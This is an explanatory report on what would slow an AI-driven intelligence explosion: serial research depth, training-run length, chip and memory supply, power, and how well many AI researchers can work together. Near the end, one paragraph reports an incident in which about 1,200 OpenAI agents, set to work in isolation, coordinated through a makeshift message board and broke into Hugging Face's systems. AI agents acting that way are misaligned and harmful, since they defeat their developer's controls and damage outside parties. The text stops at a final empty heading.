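### A 100-day cycle

To find out which steps have to wait, an analyst lists each step, how long it takes and which steps' results it needs. A step can start when the last of those results arrives. The analyst works forward from the first step to find the shortest possible length of the project, then traces back from the final step, each time to the result that arrived last, to find the critical path. Any other step has slack, meaning it can run late without delaying the project.

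Suppose an AI laboratory improves its model in cycles of 100 days, and each stage of a cycle can start only after the previous one ends. The figure is invented, and real stages can be much shorter or longer.

| | Planning | Coding | Small experiments | Large training run | Evaluation | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
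| Planning and coding ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Planning and coding instant | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Ten times faster, and experiments three abreast | 1 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 53 | 1.89 |

Making planning and coding ten times faster saves 27 days, and all further progress in those two stages can save only three more.

At the start, no single stage is the bottleneck, because halving the combined time for planning and coding, the time for small experiments, or the time for the training run would each save 15 days. Once planning and coding are ten times faster, halving their time again saves only a day and a half, so the experiments and the training run are joint bottlenecks. If the experiments are then run three at a time, halving their remaining time saves five days, while halving the training run still saves 15. The training run is now the bottleneck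 and takes up 57% of the cycle.

The changes also reinforce each other. Running the experiments three at a time, with no other change, would give an 80-day cycle, a speed-up of 1.25. Multiplying that by 1.37, the speed-up from the other change, gives 1.71, but the two changes together give 1.89, because the 20 days saved on experiments are a larger share of a shorter cycle. Measuring each change separately and multiplying the speed-ups therefore underestimates their combined effect.

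*Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a real case of the bottleneck moving, on a much smaller scale. In a contest to train a small model for database tables as fast as possible, the record fell from 41 minutes to just over five. Checking that the model had reached its target took 183 of the final 306 seconds. Even if training had taken no time, the final run would have been only 1.67 times faster.

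The result also depends on which stages have to wait for others. Suppose the laboratory's staff plan and code the next cycle during the current training run, and only the next small experiments have to wait for the evaluation. The time from the start of one training run to the start of the next is then 70 days, made up of the run, the evaluation and the small experiments. Planning and coding take 30 days and fit within the 40-day run, so speeding them up would not shorten the cycle. If planning had to wait for the last evaluation, making planning and coding instant would make the laboratory 1.43 times as fast.

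### Faster thinkers and more thinkers

In the 100-day example, it makes no difference whether coding goes faster because the programmers think faster or because more of them share the job. The distinction matters when each thought depends on the one before. Yudkowsky calls the length of a chain of such thoughts "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He thinks the twenty-first century is separated from the eleventh by a series of discoveries that would have been much harder to make in parallel.

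Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between work and depth, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies to machine learning. Work is the total number of operations in a computation, and depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. More processors can share the work, but only faster processors can shorten the time a given depth takes. Likewise, researchers working through a long argument in which each step depends on the last would finish sooner if they thought faster, but not if there were more of them.

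Thought could in principle run much faster than it does in humans. Human neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor could run about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. Because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004, he expected further speed to come mainly from better algorithms, which could reduce the number of steps in a thought, rather than from faster hardware.

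His evidence that research is deep, and not just large, is weaker. He points out that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that Intel expected its best discoveries to build on current ones. But he also reports Carl Shulman's suggestion that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries elsewhere. Cost could also explain Intel's choice, since Scherer's firms spread their attempts over time even when none depends on another.

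Yudkowsky also discusses a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and more than 50,000 people on the internet, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Together they played far better than the best of them could have played alone, but they lost. The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kasparov was reading their discussion forum and because the players couldn't copy one another's skill or hand over a half-finished analysis, as copies of an AI system might. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size, but the law also comes from human teams.

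Yudkowsky thinks that adding scientists has sped up science very little. One possible reason is that research has to happen in sequence, but he finds bureaucracy and other human habits a more plausible explanation. If he is right, the poor record of large human teams is only weak evidence that research must be sequential, and copies of an AI researcher might do much better.

Faster thought has a different weakness, because some fields are limited by access to instruments. Yudkowsky expects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, whereas mathematicians are limited almost entirely by how fast they think. He suggests telling such fields apart by checking whether equipment sits idle while researchers sleep. A laboratory that closes overnight must be limited mainly by its researchers' hours, while an observatory that schedules every minute of its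 telescope is limited by the telescope.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer to this. He argues that human thought has usually been the slowest part of research, so nobody has had much reason to build faster instruments, and that people would invest in them if they became the bottleneck. Building them would still take time, and he compares this delay to the delayed neutrons that slowed Fermi's reactor. Meanwhile, fast thinkers could extract more from the data they already had.

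AI research has an advantage over astronomy in that its main instruments are computers running software the researchers can improve. If a better algorithm reaches the same result in half the steps, the experiment takes less time.

### Which improvements had to come in sequence

In the technical paper behind his report, Trammell suggests measuring depth directly by checking whether past improvements are separable, meaning that each works whether or not the others are in place. Researchers could have discovered separable improvements at the same time. If one improvement helps much more once another is in place, the two probably had to come in sequence.

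The idea comes from a branch of computer science that studies how many questions it takes to learn something about a huge network. An adaptive tester chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, while a non-adaptive tester has to fix all its questions in advance, and so could ask them all at once. For networks where each question is whether two points are connected, earlier work had shown that fixing the questions in advance at most roughly squares the number needed, so 100 questions might become 10,000. *Non-adaptive vs Adaptive Queries in the Dense Graph Testing Model* (Goldreich and Wigderson, 2020) proves that for some properties of these networks, the increase is close to that limit.

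In other settings, asking all the questions at once can increase their number much more. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) gives the limit for Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. Ten questions asked in sequence could become as many as 1,023 chosen in advance. In networks where each point has only a few connections, some properties can be tested with a fixed number of questions in sequence, but if the tester has to choose them all beforehand, the number grows with the size of the network. None of these theorems is about research, and they don't show which case AI research resembles.

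A search for improvements involves a similar trade-off. Say a laboratory has 100 candidate changes. One of them helps by itself, and another helps only when the first is in place. Working in sequence, the laboratory needs at most 100 experiments to find the first and 99 more to find the second. To be sure of finding both in a single round, it would have to test every pair, which takes 4,950 experiments. If a third change depends on the first two, the totals rise to 297 experiments in sequence and 161,700 in a single round. A laboratory with enough compute can therefore avoid the wait when the chain of dependent changes is short, but the number of experiments soon becomes impractical as the chain grows.

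Trammell's suggested test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific discovery, the record had fallen from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds before the system cut another 1.6 seconds.

No published study seems to apply the separability test to these records, but *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first nine improvements, which brought the time down to 7.8 minutes. One introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training). The next improved Muon, and a later one spread Muon's extra work across the chips, so both had to come after it. Other changes, such as using a newer version of the PyTorch software library or less precise numbers for some calculations,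 don't obviously depend on the rest. If the three Muon steps were the longest chain, contestants could in principle have made all nine improvements in three rounds.

That reading is only a guess based on short descriptions. A setting that helps one version of a program may hurt another, and the list leaves out failed attempts that taught contestants what to try next. The order of the records is also weak evidence. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* describes the entries in its own list as "chronological records, not controlled comparisons".

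The closest experimental evidence is about language models more generally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues varied the components of a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, one at a time and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain in training efficiency over the LSTM, an older design, but the measured gain from the improvements together was 7.9-fold.

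This shortfall could mean that the improvements overlap, each making the others less necessary, in which case none had to wait for another. It could also mean that they depend on each other. Suppose two changes do nothing alone but together make training four times as efficient. Removing either one from the finished model loses the whole factor of four, so multiplying their separate effects predicts a gain of 16 instead of the actual four. Gundlach and colleagues describe their measurements as ablations, which usually means removing parts from a finished system, so their result isn't evidence that researchers could have found the improvements in parallel. To tell overlap from dependence, researchers would have to add each change to the old model as well as remove it from the new one.

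Even when improvements are separable, researchers may have to wait for a large training run to see their value. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance level both had to reach. A laboratory that ran only small experiments, however many at once, would have underestimated the advantage.

### Errors in sorting

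A laboratory that does its steps one after another may be able to do some of them at the same time. In 1942, the US authorities backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four of them into production. On a smaller budget they might have tried the methods one at a time, and an observer could have concluded that the methods had to be tried in sequence. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so trying the favourite first could have delayed the work by years. For each step that starts only after another finishes, an analyst should find out what information it needs from the earlier step and whether somebody could start sooner by guessing that information.

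Starting a step on a guess about earlier results can lead to rework, which a simple chain of steps leaves out. Suppose that, in the version of the 100-day example where staff plan during the training run, the evaluation overturns their plan half the time. They then have to repeat 30 days of planning and coding, so the average cycle takes 85 days instead of 70. If planning and coding are ten times faster, a repeat takes three days and the average is 71.5. Faster thought can therefore help even in steps with slack, because it shortens the rework after a wrong guess. Failed training runs take longer to repeat. If a quarter of all runs fail their evaluation and need repeating, the 53-day cycle grows to about 66 days. Better judgement about what to train could prevent most of that delay, but faster coding would not.

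A stage can also look parallel when it isn't, because its parts compete for the same chips. Running the small experiments three at a time saves time only if each leaves enough chips free for the others. If a single experiment can use the whole cluster, three at once get a third of the chips each and take three times as long, so the cycle stays at 73 days. AI researchers can make the shortage worse because they also run on chips. Suppose they make planning and coding ten times faster but use a third of the cluster, and the experiments and the training run slow down in proportion, from 30 days each to 45. The cycle then takes 103 days, three more than with human researchers.

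## Measuring the waiting times: training runs, chips and factories

The 100-day cycle allowed 30 days for a large training run, but real ones take longer. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, put the time to train a leading model at about three months in March 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, looked at 38 of the largest language models and found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, training a leading model would have taken more than five months by the end of 2026.

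Epoch expects this growth to stop in about 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't pay. A developer who starts a long run has to use the algorithms and chips of that day, while a rival who starts later has better ones and might release a better model on the same date. Suppose efficiency grows at a continuous rate g. A run of length T has to start T before the release, when efficiency is lower by a factor of e^(−gT), so its effective size is proportional to

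T · e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 a year and T 8.6 months, which is also Epoch's median for the longest worthwhile run.

If automated research made algorithms twice as efficient every month, the best length for a training run would fall to about six weeks. A laboratory in an intelligence explosion would therefore want shorter runs. The shortest possible length depends on how much of a run has to happen in sequence.

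### Why more chips stop helping

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how changing each weight would affect the model's error, and adjust the weights. The next step can't start until the weights have been adjusted. Within each step, the text passes through the model's layers in order, and the corrections pass back in reverse. Chips can share the rest of the work, such as processing different pieces of text in a batch.

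Larger batches mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of fairly small language models to find that point. To reach a given level of performance with batches of size B, a run needs

tokens = D_min · (1 + B/B_crit)

steps = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. D_min is the fewest tokens that could be enough, S_min is the fewest steps, and B_crit is the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save little time.

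| Batch size, relative to B_crit | Tokens, relative to D_min | Steps, relative to S_min |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 17 | 1.06 |

If the number of chips grows with the batch, the first fourfold increase in chips cuts the training time by 60% and uses 60% more compute. The next fourfold increase cuts the remaining time by less than 40% and uses two and a half times as much compute. Adding more chips after that saves almost no time.

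The minimum number of steps also rises with the amount of data. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so the minimum number of steps does too. A hundred times as much data therefore takes at least ten times as many steps in a row. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of steps depends on the amount of data but hardly at all on model size. Larger models still tend to take longer per step because they have more layers.

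The other limit is the delay in moving data within and between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that one layer's matrix multiplication takes at least about nine microseconds, including communication. In large training runs at the time, a multiplication took one to ten milliseconds, so the delay hardly mattered. Splitting the work among more chips shortens the calculation but not the delay, so the delay becomes the serial share in Amdahl's law.

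Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated what this means for a three-month training run. With most 2024 technology, chips start to lose efficiency at about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run up to then. The fastest connections already on sale would raise this to about 10^30. Beyond about 10^31, no number of chips could finish the run in three months. While bandwidth is the limit, eight times as many chips still train a model four or five times as fast, but once delays are the limit, extra chips don't speed up training. These figures come from a theoretical model and could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers would raise the limits.

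In their equations, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time allowed. Cutting the time from three months to one therefore lowers the limits on run size to about a ninth, even for a laboratory that can buy unlimited chips.

### The price of a shorter run

Most laboratories can't buy unlimited chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed by definition. With a fixed stock, halving the length of a training run halves the compute it can use. In an example from Forethought's note, the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10^29 FLOP and 100 days to train. The table shows how much compute the same chips could supply in shorter runs, and how much more efficient the algorithms would have to become to train an equally capable model.

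| Length of run | Size of run (FLOP) | Doublings of efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10^29 | 0 |
| 50 days | 5 × 10^28 | 1 |
| 25 days | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2 |
| 10 days | 10^28 | 3.3 |
| 1 day | 10^27 | 6.6 |

If software has room for 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, or about 40 doublings, then cutting the run to a single day would use up a sixth of that room. Most of it would remain, but communication delays might prevent such a short run. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, a ten-day run with the fastest connections of 2024 could reach about 10^28 FLOP before chips lose efficiency, just enough for the ten-day row. The one-day run is close to the size that no number of chips could complete in that time. On these rough figures, a laboratory could shorten its runs about tenfold with existing hardware, but going much further would require better connections or different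 training methods.

Training a smaller model on more text can also save time. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, models with 266 million parameters (weights) trained on 80 tokens per parameter did better than models with 610 million parameters trained on the usual 20, while using less time and compute. More text raises the critical batch size, so more chips can share the work. Whether the smaller model trains faster depends on how a laboratory divides the model among its chips. If chips could do all the calculations for a token at once, the larger model would take no longer per step, and training it on less text would be faster.

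### Whether retraining blocks a software explosion

Forethought's note gives a central estimate that software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or more than ten. (The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 also gives five.) If every new generation has to be trained from scratch, the laboratory also has to halve the training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

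Retraining makes more difference to a very fast explosion. A laboratory that would need one doubling without retraining needs two with it. Progress still accelerates in both cases. The calculation assumes that research stops during training, which exaggerates the delay. It also assumes that the same chips can do half the work in half the time, which becomes less realistic as runs get very short.

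The note also includes a spreadsheet model that begins just after the 100-day run. By then, algorithmic efficiency is doubling roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The version without retraining puts all the compute from that run into research, and each improvement takes effect immediately. The version with retraining splits the compute equally between research and continuously training the AI. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute, which weights each FLOP by the efficiency of the algorithms when the laboratory used it.

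Progress starts slowly in this version because the original 100 days of training make up so much of the total. Effective training compute grows 1.6-fold in 60 days, 2.5-fold in 100 and 13-fold in 200. (The note's text gives a hundredfold by day 200, but its table gives 13-fold.) The results below give the number of months before software efficiency becomes infinite, which in practice means progress has reached some limit outside the model.

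| Doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 30-day first run | Months with retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long after a 100-day run and about twice as long after a 30-day run. Both delays are much larger than the 20% in the simpler calculation, which assumes that laboratories shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. In the spreadsheet, software is already improving ten times as fast as before, but the run has not yet been shortened. The size of the delay therefore depends on how suddenly automation arrives. Epoch's reasoning about the best run length suggests that a laboratory expecting such rapid progress would cut its runs to about six weeks, between the two cases, although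 runs have so far been getting longer.

One weakness of the spreadsheet is that it sets no minimum length for continuous retraining. A minimum of several days would remove the infinity, for the reason Ord gives, but would change little in the early months, when each doubling takes weeks anyway.

### Improving a model that already exists

The spreadsheet's version without retraining has some basis in practice, since developers can improve a finished model with better prompts, tools or further training. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months its gains came entirely from post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and mostly from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI therefore didn't need a long main run before each new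 generation.

Epoch AI's estimate of what developers spend on post-training assumes that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their top speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in the main training run, because the model has to generate so much text. The gains from post-training may also run out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate that selected post-training improvements were worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute, or between two and five doublings. They think a laboratory could make and test some of these improvements in a day, but that diminishing returns would eventually make training new models the limit again. Post-training might therefore sustain an explosion through its first few doublings, when the original run is longest and retraining would cause the most delay.

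### From a better chip to a larger stock

The waits for hardware are longer. The table lists the lags that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give for the three feedback loops, and a figure for data centres from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026).

| Source of improvement | Wait before it adds much |
|---|---|
| Post-training | Days to months |
| A new model | Months |
| A new chip design | Often none before production starts, then many months to make enough chips |
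| New chipmaking technology | Months to bring it into factories, then many months of production |
| A gigawatt data centre | About 2.1 years |
| A new chip factory | Years |

A better chip design doesn't improve chips already in use. According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 100 units of computing power today will become 250 in a year, of which 150 will be new. If every chip sold from today on were twice as powerful, the new chips would add 300 units instead, for a total of 400, only 1.6 times as much as without the better design. Past data show similar delays. The performance buyers got per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of spending.

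Improvements to ASML's chipmaking machines take even longer to reach production. The factories that make parts for those machines also take time to build.

At the current pace, a gigawatt data centre begun in December 2026 would open in early 2029. A software explosion starting the same month would be over by then in every row of the retraining table except the slowest, where it lasts 27 months. Such an explosion would have to run on chips already in place or on order, and the construction industry's response would hardly affect it.

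### Memory and electric power

A finished data centre still needs chips, and memory chips were in short supply in 2026. AI processors rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that SK hynix, one of the main producers, had already sold all its chips for 2026, and that new factories for conventional memory would not open until 2027 or 2028. In April 2026, Samsung's memory chief, Kim Jaejune, warned that significant shortages would last through at least 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*). SK hynix has since warned that 2027 could be the worst year yet.

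Producers can't quickly switch from making ordinary memory to making HBM. Digital Citizen's *SK hynix Warns 2027 Could Bring the Memory Industry's Worst Supply Shortage* explains that HBM needs special manufacturing, packaging and testing, and that making more of it can take silicon wafers away from ordinary memory. Money alone won't add much supply before the new factories open. NAND Research's *Call Notes* (2025), an analyst's summary, expected the first meaningful new capacity in 2027 and major additions between 2028 and 2030.

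Part of this wait is a business decision. The same notes describe producers as expanding cautiously despite an extreme shortage and putting profit ahead of volume. A memory company that builds too many factories loses money when demand falls. Firm orders for many years ahead might therefore bring new factories sooner without engineering advances, although construction would still take years.

Electric power is the other large requirement. Epoch reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. The largest it knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Once a site is using all its electricity, it can't add computing power until it gets a new supply or replaces its chips with a new, more efficient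 generation.

Neither shortage has stopped the growth of computing power. Growth in quarterly sales has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, which is still very fast, and Epoch expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Scarce memory and power would slow the two hardware loops but would matter much less to a software explosion, which runs on chips that already have both.

### Whether a long wait stops an explosion

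Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of a feedback loop from its delay. The strength, written here as k, is the amount an improvement adds to later research, divided by the amount by which it makes further progress harder. If k is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next. The length of the cycle, τ, has no effect on that threshold, but it limits the speed. However much research a laboratory does, a small gain can't grow faster than at the rate

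ln(k) / τ

With a three-month cycle and k = 2, the gain doubles every three months at best. With k = 1.2, doubling takes more than eleven months. Adding researchers brings a laboratory closer to this maximum growth rate but not past it, whereas halving the cycle doubles the maximum. In Forethought's calculations, too, retraining delayed acceleration but never prevented it.

A delay can still determine how an explosion turns out if the feedback weakens in the meantime. In Burtsev's model, k falls below 1 as the remaining improvements get harder to find. If that happens to software after a few orders of magnitude of improvement, further acceleration has to come from hardware, and progress could be slow for years while people build factories. If software and chip technology are never enough to accelerate progress, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a full explosion to start at about the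 pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later become extremely fast. In either case, the lags would not stop the explosion, but they would give governments and companies years to respond.

Outside the laboratory, collecting data could cause a similar delay. Today's algorithms might need millions of recorded examples of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to gather. Forethought looked for such bottlenecks and was sceptical that they would keep an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

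The case for shorter lags is that AI will automate the fastest loops first and then use the results to speed up the slower ones. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. On chip production, they point out that fruit flies can double in number within days, and each new fly has a brain. They admit that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and that making flexible computing power may take longer. The example shows that some kind of computer can assemble itself very quickly, but it is little help in estimating how soon engineers could do the same with silicon.

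Construction also has less slack than many other kinds of work. Developers of AI data centres already have strong reasons to hurry, and a gigawatt site still takes them two years. Yudkowsky's explanation for slow instruments, that nobody had a reason to speed them up, therefore doesn't apply here. Superhuman engineers might find better designs or methods, but they couldn't gain much by trying harder.

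They would also have to start with existing factories and machines. Suppose that the next chip factory takes three years to build, and that each generation of factories lets engineers build the next in half the time. The waits are then three years, eighteen months, nine months and so on, and they never total more than six years. Half of that time passes before the first new factory opens. To save much of those first three years, engineers would have to speed up construction already under way or get more from existing factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore expect developers who have used up the quick gains in software to turn to chip designs that existing factories can make without a refit.

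## Estimating what more and faster AI researchers add

A laboratory's progress between training runs depends on its researchers, and full automation would give it far more of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of human ones. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, which they divide by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in a benchmark of AI research tasks, on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. A day's research might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

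The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert research ability will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that no computing power goes to paying customers. It measures only the total amount of work, so the same tokens could come from 20 million AI researchers at human speed or from 2 million who think ten times as fast. The smaller group would make more progress because its members would get in each other's way less.

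### A constant penalty for crowding

A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because an algorithm only needs to be discovered once, whereas a second identical factory doubles production. Trammell concludes that extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

Most models represent this loss with the parallel-work exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times as many make progress 100 times as fast. Each new researcher adds less than the last, but in these models there is no limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress.

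Suppose a laboratory goes from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million equally able AI researchers, a 10,000-fold increase, and nothing else limits its progress. The table shows how fast that progress would be at first, before ideas get harder to find.

| λ | Increase in pace | Time for a year's progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16-fold | 23 days |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 3.7 days |
| 0.7 | 630-fold | 14 hours |
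| 1 | 10,000-fold | 53 minutes |
| 1.4 | 400,000-fold | 79 seconds |

Some evidence supports the value in the last row. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and Chan and colleagues average its central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 is the opposite of crowding. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast.

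Chan and colleagues apply this value to the present pace of progress rather than to a sudden jump in the workforce. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With this value, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace increases tenfold in about 17 months. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill likewise think the standard model is misleading when applied far outside the conditions its data came from.

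The data constrain r, the ratio of λ to β, better than λ itself. Suppose research effort has grown at a steady rate, and technology has grown 1.25 times as fast. That history fits λ = 0.5 with β = 0.4 and λ = 1 with β = 0.8 equally well. But a 10,000-fold increase in researchers would speed up progress 100-fold in the first case and 10,000-fold in the second. Only departures from steady growth can distinguish the two pairs, and past departures have been tiny compared with what automation would bring.

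Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computing. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. If those fields grew faster than the one being measured, the count understates how much labour the progress took.

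Studies that measure effort by spending can exaggerate crowding. When a field expands quickly, salaries rise, so twice the money buys fewer than twice the people. Later recruits may also be less able than the first. Both effects make extra effort look less productive, even if nobody duplicates work. Neither applies to copies of an AI system, which are equally able and don't draw salaries that rise with demand. A λ estimated from human research spending could therefore be too low for AI researchers.

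### A ceiling on usable effort

In Trammell's example of the robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes. Trammell shows that a laboratory couldn't avoid this limit by using more chips to run every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. A model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, even if each weight were a single bit. Storing them all with present technology would take a cube with sides more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres long. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing the results of earlier ones.

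This is the first of Trammell's two limits, the serial depth of experiments. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine their work. Better tools can raise this limit. As an example, Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once.

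In his bounded model, the scarcer of research inputs and parallelization technology limits usable effort, so the outcome under full automation depends on which grows faster.

- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs, the explosion goes ahead as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
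- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

A small addition to the research equation shows how much slower the second case can be. Suppose each doubling of software quality, A, multiplies the AI workforce by 2 and the ceiling on usable effort by 2^q. Once the workforce reaches the ceiling, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λq−β), instead of A^(λ−β) as in the standard model. The results below use the earlier illustrative values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

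| q | Ceiling after one doubling of software quality | Change in growth rate per doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as high | +15% | Explosion as in the standard model |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | +6% | Slower explosion |
| 0.67 | 1.59 times | none | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | −7% | Slowing growth |
| 0 | unchanged | −24% | Rapidly slowing growth |

The dividing line is at q = β/λ, or 1/r, where the ceiling rises just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The bottom row describes a laboratory whose tools never improve, so it can make use of only a fixed number of AI researchers, however many it runs.

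With q = 0.8, progress still meets the mathematical definition of an explosion, but it accelerates so gradually that the pace takes about 42 doublings of software quality to increase tenfold, compared with 17 in the standard model. Forethought estimates that software has room for only about 40 doublings, in which case improvements would run out before progress became ten times as fast.

Trammell's argument can only weaken the case for a software explosion. If algorithms have improved more slowly than the inputs to AI research have grown, an explosion fails in both his model and the standard one. Faster improvement than that is usually taken as evidence for an explosion, but in his model the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

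### Whether copies coordinate better than people

The best reply to Trammell is that much of what makes large human teams inefficient may not apply to AI. New copies can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education or weeks of settling in. Trammell accepts this and expects that replacing human researchers with machines could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together.

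The effect of such a jump could last a long time. Suppose it raises the ceiling to ten times what the first AI workforce needs. With q = 0.8, the growing workforce reaches the ceiling only after software quality has improved 100,000-fold. By then, most of a dramatic explosion might be over. With q = 0.5, the workforce reaches it after a hundredfold improvement. Trammell is right that the ceiling is still finite after a large jump, but it could be irrelevant for the first several orders of magnitude of software improvement.

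The estimated jump could also be too small. If automation immediately grows the workforce 10,000-fold, but the laboratory's tools can use only a hundred times as many researchers as before, then 99% of the AI researchers are surplus from the first day. The laboratory could shut those down and use their chips to run experiments or to run the remaining researchers faster.

An incident in 2026 showed that large groups of AI copies can organise themselves with very simple tools, even when their developer is trying to keep them apart. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents communicated over a makeshift message board anyway, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents weren't doing AI research, though, and nobody knows how far a tenth as many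 would have got.

Similarity among AI researchers also limits how much they add. Trammell argues that even if every copy of a model were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be closely correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies with the same blind spot will all overlook the same experiment. He considers this a severe but not permanent limitation of present systems, because developers can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain. Fine-tuning might eventually produce AI teams with a wider range of approaches than human teams have.

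Trammell mentions two further ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could develop better research judgement much faster than people, which would loosen the serial limit. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that preventing such departures would help technology a great deal. His ceiling applies to the number of researchers, which he calls the main channel in most existing models, and we can infer little from it about gains from better researchers.

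### Why faster thinking avoids the penalty

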